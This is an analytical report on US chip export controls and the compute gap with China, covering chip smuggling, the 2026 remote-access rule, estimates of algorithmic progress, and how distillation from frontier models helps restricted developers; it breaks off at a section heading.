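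Trade statistics also suggest that many restricted chips have reached China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them, so servers that pass through a third country appear only in China's figures for this trade. The article acknowledges that many of these servers contain no AI chips, but prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit on some routes suggest that many do. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, which is within Epoch AI's range.

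American enforcement still depends heavily on paper declarations and the good faith of intermediaries, a reliance criticized in the Asia Society essay. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require stronger tracking of exported chips. Enforcement tightened in November 2026, when the Commerce Department put the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist. Prices suggest smuggled chips were already scarce. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

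### The rule on remote access

Rented compute was on course to become the fastest-growing part of China's supply. IFP expected it to rise from a million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad in August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Downing reports that Nvidia set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers early in November.

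The Commerce Department's own rule took effect on 19 November. It adds remote use of a chip to the earlier controls, which depended on the chip's destination and buyer. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Officials will decide on applications case by case.

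A data centre that already has its chips needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers on that scale. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. That exemption will be hard to police, because the same chips can often train language models.

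"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This US government measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about 40 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3, and more than 50 years to complete one the size of Grok 4's. The rule therefore blocks frontier training on rented chips but still allows smaller models, some of which may be dangerous.

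Two other parts of the rule are meant to limit indirect supply. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to get foreign factories to make advanced processors for them.

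According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia soon told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues also note that the rule leaves a gap, since Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. China's Ministry of Commerce said the rule interfered with normal trade.

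### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how these policies could change the gap between the compute installed in the United States and the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress restrict remote access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

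| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip output | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

IFP's figures make the doubling in 2027 plausible. To halve the 8.8 million H100 equivalents that IFP projected for that year, the United States would have to remove 4.4 million. Rented compute accounts for up to 2.8 million of that, and the other 1.6 million would have to come from smuggled and licensed chips, with no cut to Huawei's output. The estimate therefore assumes that the United States succeeds in restricting all three sources. If smuggling continued at its earlier level, the gap would be smaller.

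By 2030, China's own chip output matters as much to the gap as American policy. The gap is fivefold under a permissive policy if Chinese chipmaking does poorly, and also fivefold under a strict policy if it does well. Strict enforcement makes the gap more than three times as wide as a deal would if Chinese output is weak, but less than twice as wide if output is strong. Rhodium Group varies policy and Chinese output separately, but critics of controls argue that strict enforcement makes strong Chinese output more likely.

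None of these scenarios describes a fully cut-off developer. If the American stock grew 2.5-fold a year and the Chinese stock did not grow, a 12-fold gap in 2027 would reach nearly 190-fold by 2030. Rhodium Group's widest gap is 17-fold, which implies that Chinese compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year if American compute grew at that pace, even with enforcement and a weak Chinese chip industry. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two scenarios is most likely, which would probably make the gap smaller.

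### Why a national gap is not a gap between projects

Comparisons of countries' computing power add up chips that do very different jobs. The largest training run uses only a small part of the American total, because most of those chips serve customers or run experiments. In principle, a state could put its companies' chips into one run.

Suppose the United States has 12 units of compute and a restricted state has one. The leading American company owns three of the 12 and uses a tenth of them, 0.3 units, for its largest run. The restricted state can match that run with 30% of its stock, despite the twelvefold national gap. The real situation seems similar. China's 4.6 million H100 equivalents, by IFP's estimate, are 23 times the 200,000 H100s required for a run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's. Even at Rhodium Group's widest gap, China would have enough chips for a very large run.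 The controls take away its ability to make that run while also doing everything else.

A state would find its chips hard to combine, because rented ones sit in foreign data centres and those at home belong to competing companies. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described domestic chips as scattered among many developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs harder but not impossible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at 81,000 H100 equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. If every chip worked on one job at 40% of its top speed, the present site could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six months. Defects would probably make real performance lower.

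That is large by the standards of 2024, when the biggest data centre in the world had about 100,000 H100 equivalents. The largest American site now has about 14 times as many as Horinger, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 26 times as many, or 3.7 million, by early 2028.

Pooling chips also has drawbacks that don't show up in a count of hardware. A state that moves all its chips into training has none left for experiments, and may use its entire capacity for half a year on a design that turns out badly. Copying published methods could reduce that risk, but the state would then be following designs the frontier had already tried. Its customers would also lose service, and Chinese developers have little capacity to spare. The Asia Society essay reports that Z.AI had to cap new subscriptions to its coding product at 20% of their earlier daily level because demand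 overwhelmed its servers.

Finally, a state can pool its chips only once. If pooling raises the compute behind its best run tenfold and its stock then stays fixed, rivals whose runs grow fivefold a year erase the gain in about 17 months. If their runs grow only as fast as chip sales, the gain lasts two and a half years.

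## How much better algorithms raise the output of old chips

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can still train better models on it each year if it finds or copies better methods. This progress works in its favour, unlike chip failures and the growth of rivals' clusters, so how far it falls behind depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Published estimates of that rate are hard to reconcile. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected them for a newsletter in February 2026, and their error bars ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of that spread comes from thin data, and the rest from researchers measuring different things. Only part of the progress they measured would help a developer whose compute has stopped growing.

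### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The basic method is to fix a level of capability, find the least compute anyone had needed to reach it by each date, and calculate how fast that minimum falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early result that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. A developer still using the same chips in 2019 as in 2012 could have matched AlexNet in a forty-fourth of the training time.

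This slope shows how quickly the compute needed to repeat an old result falls. It doesn't show how quickly better methods lead to results that nobody has reached before. That is much harder to measure, because an analyst would need to know how well the old methods would have done with the new amount of compute, and companies rarely run that test. Repeating a result also tends to be easier than reaching it first, since the follower knows that the result is possible, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and may have stronger models to learn from. A cut-off developer mostly repeats results that others have reached, so the slope for old results is the one that matters for it.

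Other researchers fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale and then fitted

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain from using more compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb, a developer can divide F by exp(Δb/k) and still reach the same C. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, a developer could reach a given capability each year with about a sixth of the compute. When they looked instead at the models with the best methods, whatever their capability, the figure was about nine times.

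### The main estimates

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, is the source of a widely quoted estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. It covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study for its range of two to six times a year. These figures describe past progress, and since 2023 developers have put much more effort into post-training, the later stage in which they train the model on particular tasks and reward good answers.

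Newer estimates are higher. Aaron Scher's 2025 analysis, which is on Epoch AI's list, took the simple slope at a series of capability levels and found that compute needs fell 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher averaged the levels. Scher expected the true figure to be about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 200. Counting post-training, Ho's best guess in the newsletter was 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

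*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and some of the same colleagues, studies the cost of running models, using the prices companies charge for openly available models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. As Tadepalli reports, the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. This kind of progress lets a cut-off developer serve more users with the same chips.

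A recent experiment found a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models from scratch using the public recipe and public training text of each year from 2019 to 2025, with no more than 10^19 FLOP per model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year.

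| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year (range) | Saving if it lasted five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) | 240 |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6 (1–50) | 7,800 |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each capability level | 20 (2–200) | 3.2 million |
| Anson Ho's guess for 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10 (2–50) | 100,000 |
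| *The Price of Progress* | Running models at a fixed score | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 340 |
| Patel and Han | Small models trained afresh | 1.57 (1.5–1.65) | 10 |

The last column is the yearly figure raised to the fifth power. If the rate is 1.57, a cut-off developer's chips do the work of about ten times as many after five years, which would not keep up with growth in world chip sales. If it is 10, they do the work of 100,000 times as many, but a rate that high is unlikely to have lasted long. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs.

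### Why the estimates disagree

Each simple slope is based on only a few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that efficiency improves 5^12, or 244 million, times a year, which is implausible. xAI had probably used its compute inefficiently, and because the line starts at the first model to reach a given performance level, an inefficient first model makes the slope too steep. At one of Scher's performance levels, the slope was 30,000 times a year.

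Fitting a formula makes the same shortage of data harder to see, because Ho and colleagues could estimate k only from three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately imply yearly savings of 4, 5 and 20 times. The 2024 paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

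A second problem is that developers train their models to do well on tests. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from unsorted web pages. Qwen3 does far better on tests with far less compute, but Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people need that knowledge, but the measured saving applies to the skills Alibaba aimed at, and a developer that wants an unusual skill may find no such saving.

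Better training text accounts for much of the rest. Patel and Han attribute a 12-fold saving in compute over six years to text and 3.7-fold to model recipes. The text improved because collections grew and researchers learned to filter them, for example with a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. Using a stronger model to write training text, or distilling its answers, can save far more compute, but estimates of the saving usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. A cut-off developer without such a model can't get that saving.

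Post-training is the least measured part, because developers publish little about the compute it takes. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their gain on some tests equaled that from about ten times as much pre-training compute, according to research that Gundlach and colleagues cite. They also need much more compute for each answer, so for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, part of that gain comes from moving work from training to inference, and the same chips do both.

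Double counting may also inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that this progress was about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical post whose writer admits to having no experience of training such models, suggests how a company could arrive at too high a figure. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' top speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger number is harder to connect. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company may count that as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, though it also counts the new chips as extra compute.

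A developer that buys no chips avoids the drop, so it has no loss to recover. It can still tune its software to the machines it has, and the gain may be large if the first version was crude. One rewrite of a core calculation made some training jobs three times as fast. But the chips' top speed limits this kind of improvement. A developer that already gets 40% of that speed can gain at most 2.5-fold.

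### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The formulas so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models of two designs: the LSTM, which was standard for language before 2017, and the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach the quality that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much at a higher quality. In an earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI quotes, the Transformer's advantage also grew with scale, from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3×10^16.

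Extending the two curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model's compute in 2023, gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text also matters more in large runs, and gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that size. All the other improvements included in the paper gave a 2.6-fold gain. Together, these multiply to a gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year.

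Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore have come from two inventions that helped more as training runs grew. For a developer training with only 10^16 FLOP, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 20 over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have given from hardware.

A cut-off developer with 1,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed can do a run of about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, far above the size at which the Transformer has a large advantage. It already has those gains and keeps them, but they stop increasing when its runs stop growing. If only the 2.6-fold group continued to improve at its past rate, better model designs would save a developer with fixed compute about 9% a year.

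That figure is probably too low, and the experiments behind it are limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most about 10^18 FLOP, so their estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves by four orders of magnitude. They did not test better data or post-training. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before the newsletter without much growth in training compute, so larger training runs cannot explain that improvement.

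*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of the limit. In the usual formula, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always raise capability. In the extreme case, they help only while A is smaller than T, so with T fixed, capability can never exceed T². The paper also gives a reason to doubt that a cut-off developer would face this ceiling. Researchers may have developed methods that work best in large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A lasting shortage of compute could lead them to develop better methods for small runs instead, as university researchers already do to some extent.

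Comparisons that hold compute roughly fixed come closest to a cut-off developer's situation. One is Patel and Han's, which found a 1.57-fold gain. Its small scale probably hides gains from model design but may exaggerate those from filtering text, because a small model has less room than a large one to absorb poor material. In another, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, does much better on a broad knowledge test than GPT-3, from 2020, for the same training compute. Epoch AI estimates that this implies a gain of two to five times a year. However, OpenAI had stronger models that could help make the training data, and a cut-off developer may have none.

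The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train in three hours on eight H100s. OpenAI's 2019 training run for GPT-2 took a week and cost about $43,000. Of that 600-fold saving, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about 6-fold to cheaper hardware, which a cut-off developer would not get. The remaining 100-fold saving came over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, and better training text accounts for the largest part of it.

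These comparisons suggest that a developer working alone on a fixed stock of chips could expect to cut the computing power it needs by a factor of around two or three a year, at least while public methods and data keep improving. Ho's estimate of 10 and Scher's of 20 probably include gains from larger runs, from testing models on tasks they were trained for, and from using stronger models' outputs.

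### Publication, secrecy and staff

Chip controls don't stop a developer from reading papers, downloading data or hiring people. How much it learns this way depends on how much the leaders reveal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period studied, but the compute that developers needed to reach the same capability varied by a factor of up to 61. Even models from the same company differed a good deal, so part of this variation may be luck or specialisation. The paper concludes that much of the gain is proprietary and that methods may spread more slowly than many people assume.

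Some methods have still spread fast. Academics came close to reproducing the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first such model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with 4×10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4×10^25 for o1. Knowing that a result is possible also helps a developer choose which experiments to run.

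Even a developer that learned the leader's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would advance further in that time. The method also has to suit the follower's chips. MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs in 2025, which suggests that they could not simply copy finished methods.

Researchers who change jobs also carry methods between companies. They move in both directions, but the richest companies have the advantage in hiring. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their weights and methods, as DeepSeek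 does, and a leader that adopts a follower's method keeps its lead in compute.

Data may be easier to obtain without help from the frontier. The web text that Patel and Han used is public, and a government can pay its own experts to write difficult problems and check answers. But filtering selects from text that has mostly been collected already, and each filter needs testing. Patel and Han note that their results do not show whether developers can keep artificially expanding the supply of good data.

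### The compute that research needs

Developing new methods takes experiments, and experiments need chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute researchers used to develop each one. The original Transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight P100s, a chip from 2016. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap as low as GPT-2's training compute, or with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation because they produce exactly the same result more efficiently, though some of these needed many chips at once for a short test.

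Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would hardly slow algorithmic progress, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. But the computation used to develop each innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware 2.1-fold. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which would take those chips a month at 40% of their top speed. A company with 1,000 H100s could then complete about a dozen such projects a year if it did nothing else with them, while a state with millions of chips would need only a tiny fraction of them to do the same.

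These figures count only the successful experiments in the first paper on each method. They leave out failed experiments, the later, larger tests that show whether a method still works at full scale, and the private work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Barnett adds that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones earlier.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues instead that the leaders innovate faster. It says scarce compute encourages efficient methods and bold experiments, but that this does not outweigh the leaders' advantages in chips and staff. Scaling laws, modern language models and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described ideas that look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that a good method can look unimpressive in a small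 test, so a developer without a large cluster never finds out how good it is.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a restricted developer can innovate. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, a weaker version of the H100 made for China. Llama 3.1's largest model took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s. DeepSeek's engineers had designed a more efficient form of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another, and a model that uses only some of its parts for each word. But the most valuable of these methods work best in large runs, and DeepSeek had enough chips to test them.

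Barnett and Epoch AI partly describe different stages of research. Having an idea and showing that it works can take little compute, but finding out which ideas still work at full scale takes a lot. A follower can avoid most of that testing if it learns which methods the leaders have adopted. If the leaders keep that secret, the follower has to run the tests itself or accept more failures.

Nobody has measured how much a compute shortage slows research. In a LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, one commenter guessed that the same researchers with a fifth of the compute would make progress half as fast. If AI systems did all the research, the commenter expected progress to be 3.5 times slower, because the researchers would need compute as well as their experiments. If the same relationship held for the 12-fold gap that Rhodium Group projects for 2027 under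 strict enforcement, research would be about three times slower with human researchers and seven times slower with automated ones. Copying methods from others would reduce the slowdown, since these guesses cover only what a developer discovers itself.

### What leaders and followers each gain

Ho and colleagues' formula gives rough estimates of Pilz and colleagues' access and performance effects. It shows how a follower can gain old capabilities while falling further behind the frontier.

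Suppose a leader and a cut-off developer both use the best methods. On the single scale, those methods raise the capability that a fixed amount of compute can reach by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 depending on which family of Llama models sets k. The cut-off developer gains only this 0.3. The leader also increases its training compute, and a fivefold increase adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units. The actual frontier rose by 0.55 a year, close to the sum of these gains. For comparison, the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56 units.

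The follower would therefore gain about half as much each year as the leader, and would still pass every level the leader had reached earlier. If better methods cut the compute needed only threefold a year instead of sixfold, the follower would gain 0.18 units a year. At Patel and Han's rate, it would gain less than 0.08. These conversions are rough because the formula assumes gains don't depend on scale. If gains grow with scale, the leader benefits more from the same invention, and the performance effect widens the gap.

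*Is there "Secret Sauce"* also finds that nearly all of the advance at the frontier came with compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold while shared methods improved 7.5-fold. Technical progress made the most difference to models below the frontier, where a cut-off developer works. *The Closing Window* (2026) identifies the danger for governments there too, because each fall in the compute needed for a given capability lets someone train a model with that capability on a smaller, unmonitored cluster.

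## What distillation passes to a restricted developer

A restricted developer can learn from papers and new recruits how the leaders train their models. If it can also use a leader's model, it can distill that model by collecting its answers and training on them. Distillation mainly helps the developer with the weaker model, so it can narrow the gap, while better public methods help both sides and leave the gap unchanged.

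### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The developer writes prompts, which are questions or tasks that require the skill it wants the student to learn. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning included. The developer checks the answers, for instance by running any code they contain, and discards the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The student is usually a general model that can already use language and recall many facts, so the answers only have to add skills.

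In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The teacher model needs to answer each hard question only once, because the developer can reuse the answer in every model it trains later. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) explains that smaller firms also distil because they often can't afford good specialised data.

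AI companies also distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out. The owner of a teacher has more to work with than an outsider. When a model writes text, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the owner can train the student to match all of them. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's, the training minimises

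−Σ p(w) ln q(w)

An outsider sees only the token w* that the teacher chose, so it minimises −ln q(w*) instead. The teacher picks tokens roughly in proportion to p, so over a very large number of answers the two methods push the student in the same direction, but the outsider needs more answers to learn as much.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, uses "knowledge distillation" only for the owner's method and calls the outsider's method training on synthetic data. The owner can also read the teacher's full reasoning, which companies now often hide from customers. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to Lambert. An owner can even train both models together, as Meta did with some Llama 4 models, whose smaller versions were trained on as much data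 as the large one.

Neither method copies the teacher model. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, whereas stealing the weights gives a thief the whole model.

### What the students of DeepSeek-R1 learned

DeepSeek ran the best-documented test of distillation with its own reasoning model, R1. It fine-tuned several Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples R1 had produced. Epoch AI describes this as the form of distillation available to a model's owner, who can see its probabilities. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's published descriptions of the models mention only fine-tuning on samples. An outsider with enough of R1's answers could therefore have done the same.

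Epoch AI compares the students with R1 on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
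| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) but uses only 37 billion for each token. The largest student in the table therefore does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, but needs about a twentieth of the memory. At two bytes per parameter, it fits on a single H100. Distilling its own best model lets a developer with a fixed stock of chips serve more users, and rivals can't prevent it from doing so.

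How far a student falls short of its teacher depends on the test. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses nearly two-thirds of it on AIME. It scores 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. A developer that reported only MATH scores could make a weak student look almost as good as its teacher.

These scores don't show how good the students were before distillation. *PassNet* (2026) measures a model before and after, on the narrow skill of writing code that makes other AI models run faster. It fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 3,899 records of Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing such tasks. The model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, closing about 86% of the gap to a frontier model's score of 0.410.

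### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI finds that distilling R1 reduced the pre-training compute needed by several orders of magnitude when measured on MATH, but only several-fold when measured on GPQA. This difference suggests that a single test is a poor guide, so Epoch AI looked for cases where a student model kept about 95% of its teacher's performance across many subjects.

The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual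 knowledge. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth.

If the frontier's training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods reduce the compute needed by another three- to sixfold, its effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year. This three- to fivefold saving is then worth roughly four to seven months of frontier progress. As long as new teachers keep coming, the follower stays those few months closer to the frontier than it otherwise would, but the benefit doesn't build up from year to year.

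Distillation needs far less data than pretraining. At about 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 R1 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Lambert puts the combined total for MiniMax and Moonshot at 150 to 400 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times that would be a reasonable amount to use. But Lambert warns that quantity is a crude measure, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make the student worse for no obvious reason.

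Training on this data takes very little compute, so limits on chips hardly affect this step. By the usual rule of thumb, training needs about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 32 billion parameters would need about 8×10^20 FLOP for one pass over 4 billion tokens, or half an hour on 1,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have drawn would take about 13 hours.

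Producing the answers takes much more compute, but the teacher model's owner supplies the chips. Olmo 3's developers used millions of GPU-hours to produce synthetic data. Lambert therefore sees paid access to a leading model as a substitute for chips, especially for a company that has money but cannot buy hardware.

### Why the student still needs its own practice

The strongest reasoning models also learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A developer can't replace the student model's own attempts with a stronger model's answers, because the method works by correcting what the student tends to do. Producing these attempts takes most of the compute in this kind of training, according to Lambert.

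*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how far a model can get without a teacher at this stage. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct final answers and a set format. It learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts, over 10,400 training steps with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1, which also learned from example answers, scored 79.8%. The examples and later stages made a much larger difference on one test of code editing, where R1-Zero scored 12.2% and R1 scored 53.3%.

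*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, builds on this result to argue that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers very much. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn from rewards, and training on distilled answers helps it reach that point. Without them, a developer can have the model try each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts, which takes more compute. The harder work is building varied tasks and scoring programs that the model can't cheat, which a developer has to do for itself in any case. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so the researcher knows the practice firsthand and has some interest in defending it.

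R1-Zero is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. DeepSeek acknowledges that the underlying model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also found that its distilled students outperformed small models it trained directly by reinforcement learning. A developer with a strong base model and plenty of chips can apparently manage without a teacher, but a teacher helps much more when the developer can train only small models.

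Teacher models can also help during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards. Some developers also used Claude to write the tasks. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important to a model's performance. Lambert disagrees in *How distillation is used today*, writing that the numbers of samples were very small and that the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders throughout a large run. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a field where it has little data, such as research-level physics, and that even then a long process of further training must follow.

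The evidence supports Lambert's account of how current models were built, since reinforcement learning now accounts for a larger share of their gains. This makes chips more important to a follower than they were when followers relied mostly on imitation. Anthropic similarly argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. This claim is hard to reconcile with the half-hour of fine-tuning described above, but it is reasonable for the reinforcement learning that has to follow.

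### The accusations and the replies

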